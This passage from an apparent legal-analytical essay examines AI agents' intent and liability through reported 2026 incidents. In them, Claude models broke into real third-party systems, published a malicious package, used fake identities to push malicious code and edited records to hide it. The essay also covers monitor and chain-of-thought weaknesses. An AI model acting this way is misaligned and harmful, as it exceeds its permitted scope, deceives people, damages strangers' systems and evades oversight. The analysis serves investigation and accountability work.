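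The proxy for foresight has a similar weakness. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a model on data about a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk. But developers train language models on a large part of the internet, which describes nearly every risk, so on this view they would foresee almost everything. Warnings in the system's logs are much better evidence of foresight. A company that ignored logs showing that an action would probably destroy data is like a drug maker that disregarded its own clinical results.

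Mukherjee and Chang offer the framework as a way to organise evidence. It is persuasive in that role, provided the company can rebut the proxy with evidence that nobody had the purpose or knowledge it suggests.

### A counterfactual definition of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it in a program. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from roughly the idea that someone who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted that way had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward and colleagues express the same idea by asking whether the person would still act if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If she would not have wanted to water them had they been certain to grow anyway, she intended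 them to grow.

In symbols, let *a* be the action the agent took and *a′* another action it could have taken. Let EU stand for expected utility, the average value to the agent of the results it thinks an action might have. The agent intended the outcome *o* if, for some *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed).

Without the guarantee, *a* was the better choice. If guaranteeing *o* removes that advantage, then *o* was the reason for choosing *a*.

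People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice may give to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and save tax, and she might not give if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore let *o* be a set of outcomes, with only the outcomes the test needs. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice receives but did not donate to get.

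Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent considered possible. Ward and colleagues object, using the example of a video app that shows addictive clips to keep a user watching. The best result for the app might be that the user falls asleep with a video playing, which the app cannot bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app would then intend only that kind of watching. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect.

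### An agent that breaks into a server

Suppose an agent faces an impossible test and can either report failure or break into a server that holds the grading program. Its motive would resemble the one investigators attributed to most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent values passing at 10 units and the effort of breaking in at −1, and it cares about nothing else. It will certainly pass if it knows how the grading works and fail otherwise. Breaking in is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9 and staying out is worth 0, so it breaks in. The server's owner spends a weekend on repairs.

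| Outcome guaranteed in advance | Value of staying out | Value of breaking in | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes | 10 | 9 | Yes, as its end |
| The agent knows how the grading works | 10 | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| The owner loses a weekend | 0 | 9 | No, it is a side effect |

An agent that disliked harming the owner could also break in without intending the owner's loss. If it valued the lost weekend at −3, breaking in would be worth 6. Staying out would be worth −3 if the weekend were lost anyway, so the agent would still break in.

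Tort law could classify that loss differently. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome for its own sake or as a means. A human hacker who knew that the repairs were substantially certain to follow would intend them in the Restatement's second sense, even without wanting them. The counterfactual test identifies the outcomes the agent acted to bring about, not everything it expected to happen, so proving the second kind of intent would require separate evidence of what the agent had predicted.

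### Running the test on a real model

Nobody can simply look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only its behaviour. Let Γ(*M*) be what the agent does in a situation *M*, and let *M*ₒ be the same situation with the outcome *o* guaranteed. Leaving aside the rule about the smallest set, the agent intended *o* if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*ₒ).

In the server case, an engineer would give the agent the grading program at the start and see whether it still broke in. Suppose it breaks in during 60 of 100 ordinary runs, 5 of 100 runs in which it already has the program, and 59 of 100 runs in which the owner's staff will lose their weekend whether or not it breaks in. This would be good evidence that it broke in to learn about the grading, not to cause disruption. Investigators have used a similar method on Claude, re-running recorded episodes with one fact changed.

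Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a model far weaker than current ones. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 discussed the aspirin instead. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding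 harm.

The server experiment could go wrong in the same way. An agent that receives the grading program might stay out of the server because it suspects that someone is watching for cheating. The engineer would then mistake its caution for evidence of its original aim. Ward and colleagues also prove that the behavioural test matches their main definition only for agents that make the best choice in every situation. They think GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

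The result can also depend on how an expert describes the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who pulls the lever intends the man's death if the analysis treats the collision and the death as one event, but intends only the collision if it treats them as two. In a lawsuit over the server, the owner's expert could treat "learning how the grading works" and "breaching the owner's security" as one event, and the developer's expert could separate them. A judge would have to decide which description was right before relying on either result.

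### Intention and blame

Even a reliable result would show only what the agent was trying to do, and a developer does not share an agent's aim merely because it trained the agent. The result could still help prove negligence, because an agent that breaks in during 60 of 100 runs would probably have shown signs of the same aim in earlier tests.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. They measure how much more likely an action made a harm than some alternative would have, and reduce the blame if the alternative was costly:

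blame = (*p* − *p′*) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*.

Here *p* is the chance of the harm given what the person did, *p′* is the chance given the alternative, and *c* is the alternative's extra cost, or zero if it cost no more. The larger *N* is, the less that extra cost excuses the person. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure counts.

Suppose a developer tests agents on a network with a route to the internet, where the chance of a break-in at another company is 5%. An isolated network would cut it to 1% at an extra cost of 2, and *N* is 10. The developer's degree of blame for a break-in is

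(0.05 − 0.01) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.032.

This calculation does not use the agents' reasons, and it need not use the developer's own beliefs either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about its side effects. They would judge him by the probability of harm he would have assigned had he read it. This standard is much closer to negligence than to intent. Unlike Hand's formula, though, the calculation ignores the size of the loss, so deleting a holiday photo and deleting a hospital's records could receive the same score.

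On this definition, someone can also intend a harm and bear little blame for it. If others were certain to cause the harm anyway, that person's choice didn't change its probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this troubling when many people act together. Each fisherman in an overfished sea can say that the stocks would have collapsed even if he hadn't fished, although the fishermen as a group could have saved them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest assessing the group as if it were a single agent. That is easy to justify for a company that launches hundreds of AI agents at once, because the company decided how to run all of them, even if no single agent made much difference to the harm.

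## How investigators looked for Claude's reasons after it attacked real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, covers four incidents during security exercises and tries to explain why the company's models broke into strangers' computers. Investigators read what the models had written, questioned them, examined their internal activations and re-ran them with facts changed, much as the counterfactual test of intention requires. The work led Anthropic to revise its first explanation, that Claude had simply believed it was in a simulation.

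### The four incidents

One outside company had built all the exercises. In each, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions described the exercise as offline and did not list which systems were in bounds, but a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that stop Anthropic's public models from hacking. Individual runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

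Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install suspicious packages to study them. One firm's machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

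An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system nearby, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In four runs it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead, and in the worst run it deleted a user's account.

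In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error had broken the command for giving up. It tried seven more times. It also got into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this incident. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious.

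### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic leaned towards operational failure as the explanation because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. If they believed that, the fault lay mainly with whoever had left the internet connection open. On August 31, Anthropic described an operational security failure and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls the alignment problems recklessness, in the engineering sense, and biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing.

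Anthropic says it first relied on the models' own words because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It changed its mind after comparing those words with the evidence the models had seen, and with what the models did when investigators altered that evidence.

The new explanation adds to the old one, which matters to anyone harmed. A configuration error suggests that whoever built or ran the exercise was at fault, while a tendency in the model also raises the question of how the developer trained and tested it. Anthropic's revised explanation is fairly believable because the first one was more comfortable for the company, but it is still a company's assessment of its own product. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to conduct an independent review.

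### Reading the chain of thought

The investigators relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought alongside its actions. This works only if the model can identify its own reasons and reports them honestly, and Anthropic's tests have shown that models sometimes leave out influences on their behavior.

Taken at face value, Mythos 5's chain of thought shows it mistaking the real internet for a simulation, but one passage casts some doubt on this. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, the model noticed a sign that it had reached the real PyPI. It then wrote that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay, but in the same passage it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. The model could therefore state what would make the upload wrong, but it remains unclear whether it honestly believed that the PyPI it had reached was simulated.

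To test that belief, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the text returned after each of the model's actions, one piece at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three pieces, about 1%, as real. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

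The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model was working on its task and had no particular reason to comment on every piece of text. It had also read that it was offline, and a careful human engineer would have started from the same assumption.

A careful engineer would eventually have stopped assuming that the internet was simulated. Suppose she first puts the chance of an accidental internet connection at 1 in 1,000, and each new sign of one is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs the chances are about even, and after twenty she should be about 99.9% sure that the internet is real. The best defence of Mythos 5 is that the signs were not independent, because one very elaborate simulation would produce all of them, and the model did call its surroundings an elaborate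 simulation. But it never systematically tested whether it was in one, which Anthropic calls negligent.

In five other passages, the model responded to a sign that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. These may be only technical remarks, since none came while the model was considering a harmful action, although such indifference in a person would suggest recklessness.

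The chain of thought also misled another AI model, a monitor that Anthropic uses to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when investigators removed it. A judge who reads such a transcript could be misled in the same way.

### Asking the model questions

The investigators also cut off the recorded run at many points, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. Nobody asked the model these questions during the incident, so the answers show only what it would probably have said. This method depends on the model's honesty just as much as reading its reasoning does, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Language models classified most of the answers, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

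Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after the model's history grew too long and was replaced by a summary. Nothing outside the model had changed when this happened, so its answers evidently depended on the text it had accumulated as well as on the facts.

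Anthropic thinks the early answers suggest that the model "knowingly took actions that might be harmful". In legal terms, that is awareness of a risk, which in a person would support a finding of recklessness but is much less than the near-certainty that makes a harm intentional.

The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. It may have been holding back concerns from the operators. But a promise of privacy also hints that there is something to confess, and a model trained on human conversation could respond to that hint. Anthropic does not consider the effect large. The model also admitted possible harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%), but this difference is too small to mean much.

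Sometimes the model conceded a small chance of real harm, and the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, although it had learned nothing new. As Anthropic points out, contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of a belief. They are not necessarily lies either, since the model may have had no settled belief to report.

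### Looking inside the model

Investigators used two interpretability tools to avoid relying on the model's own account. A natural language autoencoder turns activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps", in a large body of text. Relying on either tool means assuming that it translates numbers into words accurately. Autoencoder paragraphs sometimes contain made-up details, and the lens produces only scores for single words.

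The lens and the autoencoder both found faint signs of hidden doubt. In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the lens found raised signals for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's paragraph described something as real, although the model had written nothing nearby that questioned the simulation.

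These results are weak evidence that the model knew the systems were real. The autoencoder gave no such sign in four-fifths of those actions, and a model that is 90% sure of something still has some doubt. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a simulation can contain a real, working database. When the autoencoder described one database as real while the model was treating everything around it as simulated, "real" may have meant that the database worked, not that it belonged to a stranger.

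The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising. In 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder's output repeatedly described the text as something like a justification for carrying on. Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder may merely have been summarising the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

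For the internal research model, the investigators found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model had agreed to stop. This check offers limited reassurance, because those answers contain no argument for continuing that the autoencoder could detect.

Anthropic considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That could be a problem in court, even if a judge admitted all of this evidence, because both depend on believing what the model under investigation says.

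### Re-running the incident with facts changed

In resampling, the investigators edited the record of the run, let the model continue from that point, and compared its actions with those it took when the record was unedited. This does not require the model to explain its actions. The method assumes that the edited record is close to a situation the model could really have encountered. The record also contains the model's earlier actions, and the model may continue on the same course partly because of them.

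The investigators chose two points in the Mythos 5 run, one before the model had done any harm and one just before it committed to publishing the package. At each point they added either clues that the internet was real or clues that it was fake. At the second point, clues that the internet was real raised from about 11% to 88% the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real. But the model went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs whichever clues it had seen.

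An unambiguous statement had a much greater effect. When the investigators inserted a line identifying a machine as live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

The best evidence that Mythos 5 did not know its targets were real is that it stopped when told so plainly. If it had been certain from the start, the statement should not have stopped it. The results are consistent with a model that suspected its targets might be real and continued until it could no longer doubt it, which in a person would be close to legal recklessness. A more innocent explanation is that the model was convinced that the designers of an exercise plant realistic details, so it could dismiss every clue as planted and still accept a plain statement. A less charitable one is that, after the statement, the model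 had no excuse for continuing that it could write down.

American law sometimes treats people who avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court limited this rule to people who believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The evidence on Mythos 5 does not quite meet that standard, although biased reasoning sounds similar to deliberate avoidance. The model's stated estimates of the probability were low, and neglecting to run a test is not the same as taking steps to avoid the answer.

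The investigators also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour job may therefore have little effect by the time the agent needs it, so for a company that deploys agents, a check before each risky action would be a much better precaution.

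### Opus 4.7 and the internal research model

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but it was mistaken about having permission to access it. Asked later whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it was authorised to access the system. Its most common explanation was that the organisers had an arrangement with the company, because the exercise network could reach the site and the name was nearly right. When the investigators asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

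Resampling supports this account. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site in about 69% of unedited re-runs. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate (67%), because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

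If Opus 4.7 were a person, this would be the easiest of the incidents to treat as an intentional tort. American law generally holds people liable for interfering with someone else's property even if they honestly believed the owner had agreed, unless the owner caused the mistake. Courts have rarely had to consider the much stranger belief that the property was imaginary. But since software cannot commit a tort, the finding matters mainly as evidence about the people who set up the exercise. Listing the systems in scope would have taken one sentence, and the re-runs suggest that it could have made a large difference.

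There is a stronger case that the internal research model made an honest mistake. It used about 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, to test whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation. For example, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model read 31% of the evidence from this period as signs that the internet was real, while a fresh copy that saw the same items one at a time read 66% that way. So its reading was also biased, but much less than Mythos 5's. When questioned, the research model always admitted at least some of the bias.

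The model stopped in this incident when it recognised a real company. This was less reassuring than it first seemed, because in re-runs from that moment the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But if a model that had once explained away the evidence that the company was real kept doing so, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

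The model did not seem determined to break into anything. When the investigators gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit and found it broken. Providing a working exit would have been an easy precaution, and a claimant could cite this against whoever ran the exercises without having to establish what either model believed.

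### What Anthropic found in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the training episodes it examined. They did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward them.

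In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. In training, it was right. Anthropic thinks that models that spend so much of their training in simulations may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks designed to teach limits and another without them. One such task was impossible, for instance, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake made on imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks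 had an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

This would help a lawyer suing over harm by the released model, because claimants usually have to construct a reasonable alternative design from other companies' products, and here the developer had built one itself. Anthropic could answer that it had little evidence at the time that the extra training worked, and some weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered would more naturally sue in negligence, because Anthropic was testing the model in that case, not selling it.

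### The British incident

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so a forgotten connection could not explain the attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, it used fake identities to press an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

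Some of AISI's instructions contained an error that led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. The error does not fully explain what happened, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It concedes that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. A claimant's lawyer would cite that admission, but there would be little to claim without any damage.

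When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. Courts often treat a cover-up as a sign that a person knew they had done wrong. The innocent explanation is that the agent thought it was playing the attacker in an exercise and considered covering its tracks part of the role. If so, the cover-up shows that the agent wanted the code accepted, but not that it thought the maintainer was real.

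In AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that Mythos 5 continues from when its history grows too long. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Once they had added about four, the model said more often than not, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 added, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

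Anthropic had stopped every upload by the original route by adding one line, but none of AISI's 16 statements stopped the attack. The momentum effect may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line appeared early in the model's plan, in output it had just received. AISI's statements were in a long summary, and the attack was already well under way.

This evidence comes closer to showing knowledge than anything else from the two organisations. Mythos 5 had the relevant facts in front of it and could state them on request, and a person who attacked in that position would find it hard to claim an honest mistake. However, the summary contained contradictory statements about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 may have resolved them badly. It may also never have considered the question while it worked, and a person who fails to consider a question they could answer correctly is usually careless.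 Among the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that its environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues infer that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to finish its task.

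As the attack went on, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often, though an AI grader judged that the new evidence pointed away from any link to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and towards one in only one run. That is hard to explain by an honest initial assumption that most things in a hacking exercise are simulated. Such an assumption is reasonable and can also produce errors that all point one way, but it should weaken when new evidence goes against it.

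Anthropic released its own follow-up on the same day, counting nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". To a lawyer, dishonesty normally implies that the speaker knew a statement was false. Mythos 5 certainly had the information that its identities were invented, but whether it was trying to deceive a real person or a character in a game depends on whether it believed the situation was real, which is disputed.

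AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually wrote that its tools' results were fabricated. Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

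Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. A developer sued over one of those newer models would want to present its low attack rate as proof of careful training. The claimant could reply that the model attacked less often because it recognised the test, and AISI's researchers say they cannot rule that out.

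## Whether a court could accept a model's internals as evidence

A US federal judge would have to find the readings of Claude Mythos 5's activations relevant, and the method behind them reliable, before a jury could hear what they suggested about its beliefs. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, sets the reliability standard. Activation readings would probably fail that standard today as evidence of what an agent believed, but a court would be more likely to admit them for narrower purposes.

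### Claims in which an agent's reasons matter

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In many claims, an agent's reasons do not matter. They would not affect PocketOS's complaint about Railway's API, a contract claim against Anysphere, California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, or a negligence claim against a deployer that forgot to withdraw administrator rights.

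They could matter to three issues:

- Causation in a defect claim. Suppose the photographer proposes a safer model that stops when it sees a stranger's name on a folder. That model would have saved her archive if the agent read her name and carried on, but not if it misread the file path and never took in the name.
- A developer's notice of a tendency. If the agent deleted her folder for the same reason that it had deleted others in pre-release tests, the developer had a warning about this very risk. If the reasons were different, the earlier deletions are weaker evidence of what it should have foreseen.
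- Punitive damages. The agent's reasons are only indirect evidence of the company's state of mind, but they could help show that managers released a model they knew would disregard other people's property.

Notice is the easiest of these to prove with activation readings, because the readings don't have to be right. Suppose the developer's engineers had monitored the agent's activations before release, and their tool flagged 40 of 1,000 test runs as knowingly exceeding the task. The photographer could use their report to show that the company had been warned, just as a customer's letter about bad brakes can show that a carmaker was warned even if the customer misdiagnosed the fault. She would need to prove the tool accurate only if she also wanted the jury to believe that the flags were correct.

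### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the party calling the expert shows that each of four conditions is more likely than not met: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and it applies them reliably to the case. According to the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the words "more likely than not" were added in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh, when the judge was supposed to decide them first.

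Judges usually assess a method using the factors the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), none of which is decisive on its own. They consider whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

Before *Daubert*, many federal courts asked only whether a scientific technique was generally accepted in its field. That test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the court excluded the results of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. California's state courts still apply a version of the *Frye* test to new scientific techniques, so a claimant there could not make up for a lack of general acceptance by doing well on the other *Daubert* factors.

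### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. The Advisory Committee gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four conditions to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

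The proposal has stalled. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, after mixed comments, the committee redrafted the rule but did not recommend it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the committee's plan for an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest effective date more than three years away.

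Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant because courts already have rules for sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the reply of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right that the gap already exists, since the committee itself thinks Rule 702 does not clearly apply without an expert.

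In a lawsuit over an agent, the gap would matter most for work that investigators had delegated to other AI models. For example, an AI model sorted the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a lawyer offered the model's totals through an assistant who had only run the program, Rule 702 might not apply, and Rule 707 would. The gap would matter less for activation readings, which are so technical that a party would almost certainly call an expert, who would have to satisfy Rule 702.

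The committee's draft note on Rule 707 is still a useful guide to how judges might assess such tools. Under the note, judges would usually reject an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A party could overcome this with expert testimony on how developers trained the system and validation studies showing a low error rate. The autoencoder that Anthropic used on Mythos 5 is itself a neural network, so a court's acceptance of its output would depend on that kind of study.

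The chain of thought is much easier to admit. A party can offer it as a record of what the agent wrote, like any other log, without expert testimony that it was sincere. The rule against hearsay, which restricts out-of-court statements, is also unlikely to apply. The rule exists because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, and the committee points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process at all. A jury might therefore read an agent's "confession" without hearing any evidence about whether such confessions are reliable.

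### What a single reading is worth

A likelihood ratio is a standard way to express the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Anthropic found raised signals for words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in control sentences. Suppose an expert treated these as the chances of a raised signal in a model that had doubts and in one that had none. The likelihood ratio would be

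0.116 / 0.082 ≈ 1.41.

To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio. A juror who thought the model equally likely to have doubts or not would start with odds of 1 to 1 and finish with odds of 1.41 to 1, which is a probability of

1.41 / (1.41 + 1) ≈ 0.59.

One raised signal would therefore move the juror from 50% to 59%. A juror who started at 20% would reach only 26%. Most civil claims require proof that something is more likely than not, so a careless expert could present 59% as enough, although nearly all of that figure comes from assuming the juror started at 50%.

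The calculation is only an illustration, because it requires a comparison of models known to have doubts with models known to have none, and the two percentages compare two kinds of sentence instead. Sentences about simulations may produce more signals for "perhaps" because of their subject. In that case the true ratio could be 1, and the reading should not affect the juror's view. Nobody has established the tool's false-positive rate, which is how often it gives this signal when a model has no doubts.

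Combining many readings would make things worse. Activations at neighbouring words reflect much of the same text, so ten raised signals in one passage may be little better than one. If an expert multiplied their ratios as though they were independent, the odds would still rise to about 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Measuring thousands more positions would make the expert surer that the two kinds of sentence differ, but it would not show why.

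### Tests of the chain of thought

Researchers can estimate error rates by creating situations where they know what influenced a model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

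The chain of thought still has some value as evidence despite those results. Later in 2025, METR repeated the experiment with hints that were useful only to a model that worked through several steps. The models nearly always wrote the steps down. An agent that spends ten hours breaking into a server will probably write its plan in its chain of thought too, because it also has to work through many steps. It could more easily leave out a brief thought, such as a suspicion that the server's owner is real.

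A 2026 experiment by Anthropic tested whether changing a model's written reasoning would change its actions. At the point where an internal research model had recognised a real company, the investigators wrote the start of its reasoning for it. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model backed off within ten actions in every run. It did so in 14% of runs with a neutral opening and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated. The written reasoning clearly affected what this model did. However, the experiment cannot show that the reasoning the model wrote for itself was complete, and Mythos 5 often carried on after writing that its target might be real.

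### Tests of activation readings

Some tools that read activations have done very well in the laboratory. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe, a simple formula that scores activations, to recognise deception in an open-weight Llama model. When they set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

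If those rates held in a real incident, a single flag would have a likelihood ratio of at least 95 and would raise a 50% probability of deception to about 99%. But the 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. An agent in a hacking exercise writes constantly about false identities and stolen passwords, so the probe might flag it far more often even when it is being honest with its operator.

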